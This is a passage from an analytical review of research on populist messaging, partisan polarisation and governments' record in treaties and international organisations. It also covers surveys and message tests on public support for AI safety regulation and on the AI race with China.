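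Voters may also guess a candidate's policies from populist language, so some of its apparent effect may come from the policies they imagine. PsyPost's *Populist appeals often signal ideology even when no policies are mentioned*, a report on Neuner's more recent research, describes this problem. The opponents in these messages were also mostly domestic elites, and voters might respond differently to messages that frame technology as a race against a foreign country.

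### Attacks, shares and votes

Social media rewards politicians faster than elections do. *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news organisations and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Each word that referred to the other side was associated with 67% higher odds of a share, which would raise a 10% chance of a share to about 16%. The association was stronger for politicians than for news organisations. Timing may explain some of the association, since politicians probably attack their opponents most during scandals and important votes, when people share more political news anyway.

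Platforms' ranking systems can increase the reward. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected with a feed that showed the latest posts first. The algorithm selected more posts hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

Shares are a poor guide to votes. An enthusiast can share a hundred posts but cast only one vote, or none if they live in another state or country. The share count also doesn't fall when a post puts people off. A politician could therefore post the kind of populist argument that Kollberg and colleagues tested, see it spread among supporters, and not notice that it had made a worse impression on everyone else. Shares may still be useful, because attention can bring donations, volunteers and news coverage.

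*The Populist Dynamic* (Galasso, Morelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that used real votes from Italy's 2020 referendum on reducing the number of members of parliament, a change that two populist parties had championed. The researchers showed online video advertisements against the change in 200 municipalities. In half of the municipalities, the advertisement challenged the populists' claim that the change would save a lot of money without harming representation. In the other half, it attacked populist politicians as corrupt and opportunistic, which is how populists often describe their opponents.

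The attack held viewers' attention slightly better. *The Effects of Fighting Populism on the Populist Dynamic* (Galasso, 2024) reports that the attack raised abstention by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points but did not increase the No vote. It kept potential Yes voters at home, at a cost of about €1.66 per voter.

The advertisements may have backfired later. The committee behind them had links to Italy's Democrats, who did 0.7 points worse in the 2022 national election in places where either advertisement had run than in comparable places where neither had. Brothers of Italy, a newer populist party, did 1.3 points better where the attack had run and 0.9 points better where the more factual advertisement had run, and the gap between these two gains could easily be due to chance. Galasso concludes that traditional parties should be wary of using populist methods against populists, but the aggressive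 tone may not have been the reason for Brothers of Italy's gains.

### When attacking cooperation pays

Most voters know little about international agreements. *Politicizing International Cooperation* (De Vries, Hobolt and Walter, 2021) argues that these agreements become a domestic political issue only when some of the public is dissatisfied and a politician sees an advantage in taking up the complaint. Politicians can often choose which public attitudes to emphasise. In a 2013 survey covering more than 20 countries, 68% of respondents agreed that international bodies should be able to enforce solutions to problems such as pollution. But only 37% thought their own country should follow an international decision its government disagreed with, and 48% thought international organisations were taking too much power from national governments.

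The politicians with most to gain from raising a new issue are usually those who are losing on the existing ones. Europe's established parties have mostly supported the EU, and many are divided over it internally. Attacking it could split their supporters and lose them potential coalition partners. Challenger parties have less to lose and can appeal to voters who are more sceptical of the EU than the established parties are. Left-wing challengers have tended to attack the EU over austerity, and right-wing ones over national identity.

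Governments can also gain by blaming an international body for their own failures. De Vries and colleagues suggest that President Trump's 2020 announcement that the United States would leave the World Health Organization could be seen as an attempt to distract from the country's poor response to Covid-19.

This pattern fits the second step of the four-step claim, that politicians use such messages for the rewards. But people who sincerely dislike the EU are also more likely to start or join a challenger party, and they would attack the EU even if doing so won them no votes.

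Electoral rules affect what politicians can achieve with such attacks. Proportional representation makes it easier for a new party to enter parliament, but coalition partners may restrain it, as happened to Austria's Freedom Party. New parties face higher barriers in countries such as Britain and the United States, but a politician who takes over an established party there, as Trump and Boris Johnson did, can affect international cooperation much more.

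Referendums give opponents of cooperation a more direct way to oppose it. De Vries and colleagues count 84 referendums on international cooperation between 1972 and 2019, about two-thirds of them on European integration. Voters rejected new or continued cooperation in about half of those held from 2010 onwards. The rate would probably be lower if every agreement went to a vote, because governments and campaigners tend to call referendums on subjects that are already controversial.

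A public vote can also settle an argument in favour of cooperation. In 1986, 76% of Swiss voters rejected membership of the United Nations, but 54.6% approved it in 2002, and the subject then largely disappeared from Swiss politics. Some politicians, such as President Emmanuel Macron of France, have campaigned for closer cooperation.

Most international bodies never attract this much attention. De Vries and colleagues mention the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as one that rarely features in public debate. An agreement on a dangerous technology can evidently stay out of electoral politics, although AI affects voters' lives more visibly than chemical weapons do.

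### Messages about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk, including human extinction, came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

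This method compares messages only with one another, so the scores don't show whether a message had any effect or whether anyone would sign a petition because of it. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. In the mental health theme, two messages scored about average, but one about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the score for the whole theme.

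Trippenbach and several of his colleagues work for organisations that want more action on AI risk, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Their results are still awkward for the many campaigners who have emphasised extinction.

A message about jobs or children need not be populist or zero-sum, but it could easily become part of a campaign against technology companies. In a separate survey in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A populist who appealed to that distrust would probably call for stricter rules.

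Those rules might be mostly national, since a government can restrict children's use of chatbots, pay for retraining or make companies liable for harm without waiting for other countries. Extinction is the theme most likely to require agreement among rival powers, and the messages about it did worst. A politician guided by these results would have little reason to talk about a treaty. But Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask people which remedies they preferred, so the test does not show whether concern about jobs or children makes voters less interested in international agreements.

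One hope is that national action on everyday harms will also reduce larger dangers. A government that introduced safety testing and independent audits to protect children could later use them to look for catastrophic risks. These measures might also help it show another country that its developers were keeping to an agreement. But Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could end with symbolic measures, such as age limits for chatbots, that do little about the larger risks. Concern about jobs could even discourage cooperation if politicians persuaded voters that strict rules at home would send work to countries with looser ones.

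## Experiments on cooperation, partisan judgement and AI regulation

Polarisation could obstruct cooperation even if divisive messages won few votes. People who dislike the other side may refuse to work with it when both would gain, or reject a good policy because the other party proposed it. Researchers have tested for both in experiments, often with real money. Others have asked people what rules they want for AI, and whether they would still want them if China might pull ahead.

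### Divided networks

Some joint projects fail even though everybody wants them to succeed. Vasconcelos, Constantino and colleagues (2021), in *Segregation and clustering of preferences erode socially beneficial coordination*, modelled a trust dilemma with many players, in which an action benefits people only if enough of them take it. Everyone agrees that it is the best course, though some would gain more than others, and anyone who acts alone ends up worse off. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study gives the example of moving to a safer messaging service, which is of little use until one's contacts move too.

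People in the model may differ in how much they value the shared goal, and they may know little about anyone outside their own social circle. Differences in how much they value the goal do not harm coordination and can even help it. Separate social circles can prevent coordination, mainly when people with similar preferences cluster together, because they then misjudge the population from their own contacts.

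Suppose, for example, that 100 people would all benefit from moving to a safer messaging service. If each waits until half the others have moved, nobody moves. But if ten would move straight away, ten more once they saw ten people move, another ten once they saw twenty, and so on, everyone ends up moving. This fails if the first ten know only one another, because the next ten never see anybody move and so stay where they are, as does everyone after them.

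Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their ideas in an online experiment with 750 people, randomly varying how much participants stood to gain from each option and what they knew about one another. The results supported the idea that polarisation can block a change that could benefit everyone. In Princeton University's *Political polarization and its echo chambers* (2021), Elke Weber, one of the researchers, blames networks that restrict communication between the two sides rather than disagreement about values.

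If this carries over to AI, two parties or governments would each need to think that the danger justified joint action, and to know that the other thought so too, but they would not need to agree on how dangerous the technology is. However, everyone in the experiment preferred the same outcome, so the result does not cover people who think AI rules would do more harm than good. The researchers also created the divisions by varying payoffs and information, rather than by bringing together people who already disliked each other.

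Poor information can cause similar problems in groups with no opposing sides. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) gave the members of each group the same goal, but only local and unreliable information about how to reach it. Groups agreed on the right action less often in larger networks with fewer local connections, where small pockets of people held on to a mistaken belief.

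Princeton University describes a model, tested with Twitter data, in which social media users who unfollow news sources they distrust end up in politically separate networks without intending to. But Gradwohl, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2023), in *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, found the opposite tendency among 244 groups of six. They rewarded each group for agreeing on a colour, although members had reasons to prefer different colours. Players who could choose their own connections tended to avoid people who already agreed with them. These players had a reason to reach those who disagreed, since the group needed a consensus, but people who follow politics online usually have no such reason.

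### When a choice gets a party label

Party loyalty can also stop people from changing course even when no opponent is present. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, formed groups of only Democrats or only Republicans. In each round, members played in random pairs and earned money if both partners chose the same one of two options. Once a group settled on an option, the researchers changed some members' payoffs so that the other option paid them more whatever their partner did. If the whole group had then switched, some members would have earned more and none would have earned less.

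In some groups the two buttons showed neutral symbols, and in others they showed partisan images, including a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden. The partisan images didn't affect the payoffs, but they made it easier to agree at first. Every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden. After the payoffs changed, the groups with neutral symbols soon switched, including many members whose own payoffs had stayed the same. In the groups with partisan images, some members switched and others didn't, so partners kept failing to match and earned less.

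Ehret and colleagues measured how far the new choice spread beyond the members who had been given a reason to switch. On their scale, 0 means it spread no further and 1 means everyone adopted it. Groups with neutral symbols averaged 0.69, while groups with partisan images averaged slightly below 0, though their difference from 0 could be due to chance.

An AI safety measure could run into the same difficulty if voters came to see it as belonging to one party. The effect might be much weaker, though, because a picture of a presidential candidate at election time is about as strong as party labels get, and few people associate a technical reporting rule with either party.

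### What partisans will give up

Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, tested whether people would rather help their opponents or hurt their own side. They told participants that organisations on both sides of an issue, such as abortion or gun control, would receive donations. Participants then had to either add $1 to the other side's donation or take $1 from their own side's. The 595 Americans and Britons who faced this choice helped the other side only 26% of the time. Liberals and conservatives chose similarly.

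In another experiment, 268 Americans chose repeatedly between adding $1 to the donation of an organisation on the other side of the abortion debate and taking between $0.10 and $10 from the donation of one on their own side. On average, participants would let their own side lose $3.85 to avoid giving the other side $1. The median was $1.50, and the average was higher largely because 28% of participants would let their own side lose the full $10.

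Gershon and Fridman think people avoid helping opponents because it conflicts with their sense of who they are. In a later experiment, 41% of participants who had written about a typical Monday evening helped the other party, compared with 30% of those who had written about a time when they identified strongly with their own party. Zero-sum thinking doesn't explain the behaviour, because someone who believed that a dollar for one side was equivalent to a dollar lost by the other would have been indifferent between giving a dollar to opponents and taking one from their own side. Participants also tended to think that their own side used money more effectively, so they had reason to see taking a dollar from it as worse for their cause.

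Participants were more likely to help people on the other side of the abortion debate when they thought their own side approved. After reading that 70% of those who shared their view had chosen to help, 58% did the same, compared with 39% of those who read no such statement. A party leader who openly accepts a compromise might have a similar effect on supporters.

This experiment is only a partial guide to agreements between rivals. Participants were giving up a charity's money rather than their own, and no option made both sides better off. When Gershon and Fridman offered participants a choice between adding $1 to their own side's donation and taking $1 from the other side's, 72.5% preferred to help their own side rather than harm the other.

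### Trust and spite between parties

Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, studied trust between Democrats and Republicans in the autumn of 2024. In their first game, one player received $2.50 and could keep it or send it to a second player. If the first player sent it, the second could either choose $3.75 for each player or take $11 and leave the first with nothing.

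A second player who takes the $11 may just want the money, so the researchers designed another game to remove that motive. The second player received $2.50 if the first player sent it, and then decided at no cost whether the first player got $3.75 or nothing. The researchers call this the "nastiness game" because the second player gains nothing by leaving the first with nothing. They paid every tenth participant according to one of that person's decisions.

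| Decision | Partner from own party | Partner from other party |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust game** (346 people) | | |
| First player sends the money | 63.3% | 44.5% |
| Second player takes everything | 33.5% | 53.5% |
| **Nastiness game** (494 people) | | |
| First player sends the money | 74.1% | 47.2% |
| Second player leaves the first with nothing | 8.1% | 34.0% |

Second players treated people whose party was unknown to them about as well as members of their own party, so the difference came from treating opponents worse. Many of those who left an opponent with nothing thought they should do so. Democrats and Republicans behaved much the same way.

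Fetchenhauer and colleagues conclude that participants were right to be sceptical of their opponents, but participants were too sceptical. In the nastiness game, they expected 36% of opponents to pay them back, and 66% did. At the expected rate, a first player who sent the money to an opponent would have received $1.36 on average. At the actual rate, the average would have been $2.48, almost as much as the $2.50 a first player could keep, and the second player would have gained $2.50 as well. In a trust dilemma, this kind of pessimism could be enough to make parties race when they would otherwise have held back.

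Changing people's feelings may not change their behaviour much. In a further experiment, half of the participants watched an advertisement in which people with opposing views built furniture together and then talked over a beer. Those who watched it liked their opponents slightly more, and 21.9% of them left their opponents with nothing, compared with 28.5% of the other participants. They were not significantly more likely to trust their opponents with money.

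Working together may reduce partisan hostility. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports on Tango, an online quiz that puts Democrats and Republicans on the same team, where each needs the other's knowledge. An hour of play made participants warmer towards the other party and more generous with money. The researchers compared the effect to undoing about 15 years of rising polarisation, and some of it lasted long after the game. Knowing other people's reputations may also help. *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members* describes a network game in which players preferred to connect with members of their own party, but this preference was weakest when they could see how others had treated members of both parties.

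All these games leave out much of what happens between governments. Players were anonymous, the sums were small and most encounters happened once, whereas negotiators meet repeatedly and can demand inspections. Some games also lack any option to cooperate with the other side. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) let 425 Democrats and Republicans keep money, use it to help their own group, or use it to help their own group while harming the other. Participants could not use it to help both groups. Even here, people's general willingness to favour their own group or harm the other poorly predicted what they did. Together with age, gender and general generosity, it explained only 4% of the variation in harmful contributions.

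### Judging a policy by the president's party

*Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) describes a survey experiment on how partisanship affects people's judgement of their leaders. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to an imaginary crisis with a foreign adversary. Half read that Kamala Harris was president and half that Donald Trump was, and all read how the president had responded. People tended to approve of the response if the president came from their own party and disapprove of the same response if the president came from the other. The effect was larger among strong partisans.

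Some of this may be reasonable, since a voter who trusts Harris's judgement more than Trump's, or the reverse, may expect the same policy to work better under that president. An experiment that changes only the president's name cannot distinguish this from blind loyalty. In either case, a president's supporters are unlikely to punish a poor decision, and opponents are unlikely to reward a good one. Myrick sees this as one way polarisation makes democracies less reliable partners.

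The effect could help or harm an international agreement. A president's supporters might accept concessions they would have condemned from the other party, while opponents might reject terms they would otherwise have liked. The models of weak treaties assume that voters choose a party for its treaty policy, but Myrick's experiment suggests that many judge a policy by the party behind it. However, the experiment involved a crisis rather than a treaty, and approving of a president's action is different from basing a vote on it.

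In an earlier study, *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Myrick found little evidence that foreign threats reduce polarisation. She used congressional speeches, opinion polls and a survey experiment about a threat from China, and concluded that people's responses depend on the domestic politics of the time. The US war with Iran in 2026 fits this pattern. Myrick observed in April that a large majority of Republicans supported Trump's actions, even though intervention in the Middle East fitted poorly with the "America First" policy he had campaigned on. A large majority of Democrats opposed them.

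Congress is less divided on some other matters. Myrick lists sanctions on hostile governments, defence spending and investment to keep up with rival powers in technology. Rivalry with China may therefore unite American lawmakers in wanting to compete harder, but that would not make an agreement with China easier.

### What people want from AI rules

Proposals without a politician's name attached give party loyalty less to work on. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, put such proposals to 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed in three respects:

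- whether the aim was to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation;
- whether governments or technology companies would develop the rules;
- whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

This is a conjoint experiment, like those on populist candidates. Because the features varied at random, any difference in how often people chose safety and innovation proposals must be due to the aim or to chance.

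People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This figure somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. It implies that people chose safety in about 61% of the remaining pairs. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

The results varied between countries:

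| Country | Aim | Who makes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
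| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the difference was not statistically significant. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's choices most obviously affect others.

China and the United States, the two exceptions on international rules, are also the countries whose agreement matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers have less to gain from shared rules, as studies of trade and environmental policy have also found. A Chinese government that agreed to international limits would go mildly against its citizens' stated preference, while an American government would face little demand for an agreement and little resistance to one.

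Left-right ideology made no difference to people's choices or to their general support for AI regulation, although the researchers had predicted that people on the left would be keener on government rules. People's views of AI mattered much more. Those who saw it as risky, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly had a stronger preference for safety.

But the ideology measure came from three questions about income equality, public ownership and the role of government. It did not include party support or feelings about the other party. The finding therefore concerns ideological differences on economic policy, and affective polarisation could still influence opinions about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also combined the seven countries for this comparison, so a gap in the United States could disappear in the average.

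The answers seem reliable enough to support the main findings. Only 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, which told them to tick "Radio" and "TikTok" regardless of where they got their news. But preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably made the differences look smaller. Less educated people were underrepresented in several samples, so the researchers gave their answers more weight.

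### Whether talk of a race changes minds

None of these proposals mentioned a rival country, but an earlier American experiment did. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, tested how messages about an arms race with China affected support for military investment in AI and for cooperation. Most of the messages had little effect, but one that warned of the risks of an arms race led to 27% less agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it took place before ChatGPT. Few people then had a reason to think about AI, so the same messages might work differently now.

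In an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of Americans surveyed preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which more Americans supported limits on AI than thought it important for the United States to lead China in technology. A coalition of artists' organisations that campaigns for such limits commissioned that poll.

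RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broad agreement that US leadership in AI matters to the national interest, with men and older people rating it as more important. A person can easily want both US leadership and strict safety rules. Pollsters can therefore get quite different impressions of public opinion depending on whether they ask about the two separately or make people choose.

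These surveys cannot show how framing AI as a race with China affects opinion, because every respondent answered the same question. To measure that effect, researchers would have to describe the same rule to two randomly assigned groups and mention China to only one. Even a large effect might fade once people heard the other side's argument, as they would in a real campaign.

### How far the American parties differ on AI

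Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. American polls from the same year show some partisan differences, but the size of the gap depends on the question.

Republicans and Democrats differ most on the AI race. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the AI leader. Trump has said that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Republicans may be following his lead, or he may be saying what they already thought. Democrats worry more about losing work. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 50% of employed Democrats feared losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 41% of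 independents and 32% of Republicans.

The gap between the parties seems to shrink when pollsters ask about safety rules. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, mandatory safety standards had more support than any alternative offered, including no regulation and a ban. The institute calls the differences between the parties negligible. Most questions presented each option with the strongest objection to it, which makes the answers more informative than simple approval. But the margin of error for the whole sample was 4.2 points. If each party made up half the sample, a gap of about 8 points between them could still be due to chance, so the poll can rule out a very large difference on safety standards but not a moderate one.

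A Democrat who worries about jobs and a Republican who worries about China may therefore both support safety standards, but they might disagree about what to do next. The Republican could object to a rule that applied only to American companies, and the Democrat might care more about help for displaced workers than about a treaty.

### Whether voters are to blame

If these results hold, it is hard to blame the lack of AI safety rules on public opposition. Lundgren and Tallberg say US policy, which emphasises innovation and self-regulation, is out of line with Americans' own preferences. They expect policies that match public preferences to last longer. That would depend on whether people care enough about AI to vote on it. A forced choice doesn't measure this, because someone who barely has an opinion counts as much as someone who would change parties over the issue. In the message test by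 Trippenbach and colleagues, the AI messages about extinction did worst.

Voters may also support a real proposal less than a hypothetical one, because a real proposal has a sponsor and Myrick's findings suggest that many Americans would judge it by the sponsor's party. An experiment could test this by adding a president's name to the kind of proposal Lundgren and Tallberg used. If support collapsed among the other party's voters, the broad agreement in these surveys would not reliably predict whether a treaty could pass.

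Most of the proposals also came with no mention of their drawbacks. Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents about the benefits and risks of AI in general, but not that an international rule might delay a useful medicine, raise the cost of a product, let foreign inspectors into American data centres, or fail because another country cheated. Change Research's question about falling behind China includes one such drawback, and a majority accepted it, but respondents lose nothing by accepting a loss in a survey. In the games between partisans, people could lose real money, and distrust made many of them unwilling to take the risk.

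In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, a university-level education and managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other respondents did. If politicians and company executives resemble that group, policy could favour innovation more than the public would like, even without polarisation or populist campaigns.

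## The record of populist and polarised governments in treaties and organisations

Surveys and games show how people react to a rival party or a hypothetical policy. To learn what governments do in office, researchers have studied decades of treaty ratifications, withdrawals, confidential statements and official statistics. Most populist governments stay in international organisations, and some participate actively while attacking them in public. The United States has recently been an exception.

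### Three advantages that polarisation may weaken

Political scientists have long argued that democracies have advantages in foreign affairs because their leaders answer to voters, legislatures and courts. In her 2025 book *Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick identifies stability, credibility and reliability as three of these advantages. She argues that all three weaken under extreme polarisation, when ideological and affective polarisation rise together and reinforce each other.

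Foreign policy is stable when it changes little from one government to the next. Parties expect to lose office sooner or later, so they have a reason to leave some matters to non-partisan institutions. But in a polarised country, politicians may gain more by exciting their own supporters, for example by promising to undo the other party's international agreements.

Foreign governments are more likely to believe a government's threat when the opposition at home also supports it. In the Democracy Works podcast interview *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), Myrick gives the example of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both American parties supported President Biden's first response, and Republicans who criticised it mostly wanted him to do more, but within 6 to 12 months the parties' positions had diverged.

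Reliability means keeping promises to allies. Democracies usually need the approval of a legislature or the voters for a major commitment, so they make fewer commitments and tend to keep them. If lawmakers stop checking a president from their own party, that president can make and break commitments alone.

For her 2021 dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics*, Myrick collected data on the foreign policy positions of leaders in 55 democracies from 1945 to 2015. She concluded that polarisation over foreign affairs mostly harms all three advantages. Her evidence on credibility and reliability comes mainly from the United States, where she used survey experiments, data on politicians' behaviour and interviews in Washington.

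The main difficulty is separating the effects of polarisation from those of other changes that accompany it. According to Review of Democracy's *When Democracies Start to Self-Destruct*, ruling parties in Hungary and Poland have rewritten the rules to secure a lasting advantage. Such a government might be an unreliable partner because nobody can restrain it, even if its voters did not dislike one another. Myrick acknowledges that no single piece of her evidence is decisive.

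American foreign policy is also less polarised than that of some other democracies, including South Korea, Taiwan and Israel. Myrick thinks the American parties are moving apart mainly on particular subjects, such as migration, international institutions, climate and global health. They could easily divide over an agreement on dangerous pathogens or AI too, because it would probably involve an international institution and a threat that military force cannot remove.

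### Agreements that a successor can cancel

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which usually means votes from both parties. Myrick observes that presidents increasingly use executive agreements or non-binding political commitments instead. These do not need bipartisan support, but a later president can withdraw from them more easily, as Trump did from the Iran nuclear deal.

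Polarisation can give governments a reason to sign treaties that bind their successors, which is the hopeful result in Harstad and Kessler's model. But it can also prevent ratification, since an American president who wants to bind the next one may be unable to find 67 senators who agree.

The trend doesn't prove that polarisation caused the change. Executive agreements are also quicker and leave the president more freedom, so presidents might prefer them even in a united country. A better test would compare similar agreements from periods when the Senate was more and less divided.

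Foreign opinion of the United States may not recover when the presidency changes hands. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* summarises a study in which Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found that polarisation among the American public lowers foreign trust, whichever party controls the White House or Congress. The finding is based on survey responses, however, and a government might sign an agreement with a country its citizens distrust.

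### What a withdrawal costs

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt estimates how much cooperation a country loses when it leaves a treaty that others keep. He collected 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from the United Nations' public register, covering 1945 to 2010. The register contains 572 cases in which a country left a treaty on its own. Because one departure can prompt others, he focused on the 222 in which the country was the first to leave.

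Schmidt then counted how often other countries joined treaties to which the departing country already belonged. Using a difference-in-differences design, he compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it, before and after the withdrawal. In his simplified example, members join an average of 1.5 such treaties before the withdrawal and 0.5 after it, while non-members join 1 before and 0.5 after. He subtracts the non-members' fall of 0.5 from the members' fall of 1 and attributes the remaining 0.5 to the withdrawal.

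In the real data, members' ratifications fell by 7.9% relative to non-members' over seven years. The average treaty in the study had about 25 members. At their earlier rate, they would have made 368 ratifications in total over that time, but the estimate implies 339. Non-members did not change their behaviour, although they also knew about the withdrawal. Schmidt concludes that leaving a treaty damages a country's relations with the remaining members rather than its reputation everywhere.

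The comparison assumes that members and non-members would have followed similar paths if nobody had left. Their paths were similar before the withdrawals, and when Schmidt tested the result by dating each withdrawal two years early, he found no effect in those two years, so an older quarrel is less likely to explain the result. But members may differ from non-members in ways he could not measure, such as how much the treaty mattered to them. The register also omits countries that stop complying without giving notice.

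Withdrawals that attracted more attention did more harm. Withdrawals from economic and security agreements also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while those from environmental and human rights agreements did not. A country that left an AI agreement with military importance might therefore find it harder to reach trade agreements. However, only nine of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties, so this is uncertain.

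Leaving an organisation seems to do a country similar harm. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves, and that the country is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But one chapter of the book reports that the material losses from leaving economic organisations are limited on average. One reason may be that countries mostly leave when they expect to lose little, so the average could understate the losses from leaving a more important organisation.

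None of this evidence shows that polarisation causes withdrawals. Schmidt's data do not include the reasons for leaving and end before Trump took office. His estimate is most useful for judging the consequences of breaking a commitment, regardless of who breaks it.

### Whether rivals take advantage

Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, found no robust evidence that divisions within the United States embolden its adversaries. They tested this claim, which American commentators often make, in two ways.

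The first test, a survey experiment in China, measured whether reminding people of American polarisation affected their views on Chinese foreign policy. For the second, Myrick and Wang used a database of international events to see whether rival governments became more hostile to the United States after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Random assignment makes the first comparison fairly reliable, but the Chinese public does not make Chinese foreign policy, and many respondents may already have thought of the United States as deeply divided. The second test depends on a single episode two weeks before Biden took office. Other events could have hidden a response, and rivals may have preferred to wait for him.

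A rival can also distrust a divided country without becoming more aggressive. China might leave its military policy unchanged and still refuse an AI agreement that it expected the next American president to cancel. The study therefore weakens the claim that polarisation invites attack, but it provides little evidence on whether polarisation prevents agreements.

### Who leaves international organisations

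In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) find no systematic link between withdrawal and either populism or nationalism. Populists do have an obvious reason to leave international organisations, which they can present as clubs for a foreign elite. The two researchers searched news reports and archives for withdrawals from organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The rate has not risen in recent years.

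Their statistical tests and case studies point to two better predictors of withdrawal. Countries are more likely to leave when their policy preferences have moved away from those of other members, because they dislike the rules and are unlikely to win a vote to change them. Countries losing power are also more likely to leave, since their bargaining position will be worse later.

Governments often use withdrawal to bargain. By some calculations, about 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He dropped the threat after winning lower costs for the country. Around half of the countries that leave an organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under President Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under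 Trump and returned under Biden. It is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

Domestic politics still has some influence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that talk of leaving an international organisation appeals to certain voters if politicians connect it with the national interest. But a leader can win that support by threatening to leave without ever doing so, which may be why populist rhetoric is much more common than withdrawal.

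Whether studies find a link between nationalism and withdrawal depends partly on how researchers measure nationalism. Measures taken from party platforms show no significant link, while a measure based on experts' later ratings does show one. The experts may have rated some governments as nationalist because those governments had left organisations, which would make the second result circular.

A more serious problem is that populism could work through one of the other predictors. Suppose a new populist leader moves a country's foreign policy far from that of other members, and the country then leaves. A statistical test that compares only countries with equally unusual foreign policy preferences would miss the leader's part in the withdrawal. The count also gives a small commodity group the same weight as the World Health Organization (WHO), and leaves out treaties with no organisation attached,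 including some arms control treaties.

A powerful country's exit can matter more than the exits of several smaller countries. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries followed by 2017. They may have been copying Britain or may have shared its complaints. But the remaining members may find it easier to agree after an exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that WHO members might not have reached their pandemic agreement if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations.

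### Hostile in public, active in private

Populist leaders who stay in an organisation may participate in it more than their speeches suggest. Carnegie, Clark and Kaya (2024) argue in *Private Participation* that these leaders prefer to cooperate in ways their voters cannot see, which lets them benefit from an organisation without the political damage of seeming to submit to it.

Carnegie and her colleagues drew their evidence from confidential statements that executive directors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) make for board meetings. The IMF releases these statements only after several years. The Journal of Politics Blog's *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* describes their analysis of about 55,000 statements from 1987 to 2017. After controlling for other relevant factors, they found that countries led by populists submitted about 80% more statements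 than other countries.

An automated analysis of wording found that statements from populist-led countries were just as positive as those from other countries. But populist-led countries were less likely to cooperate in ways the public could see, such as entering an IMF loan programme with conditions attached.

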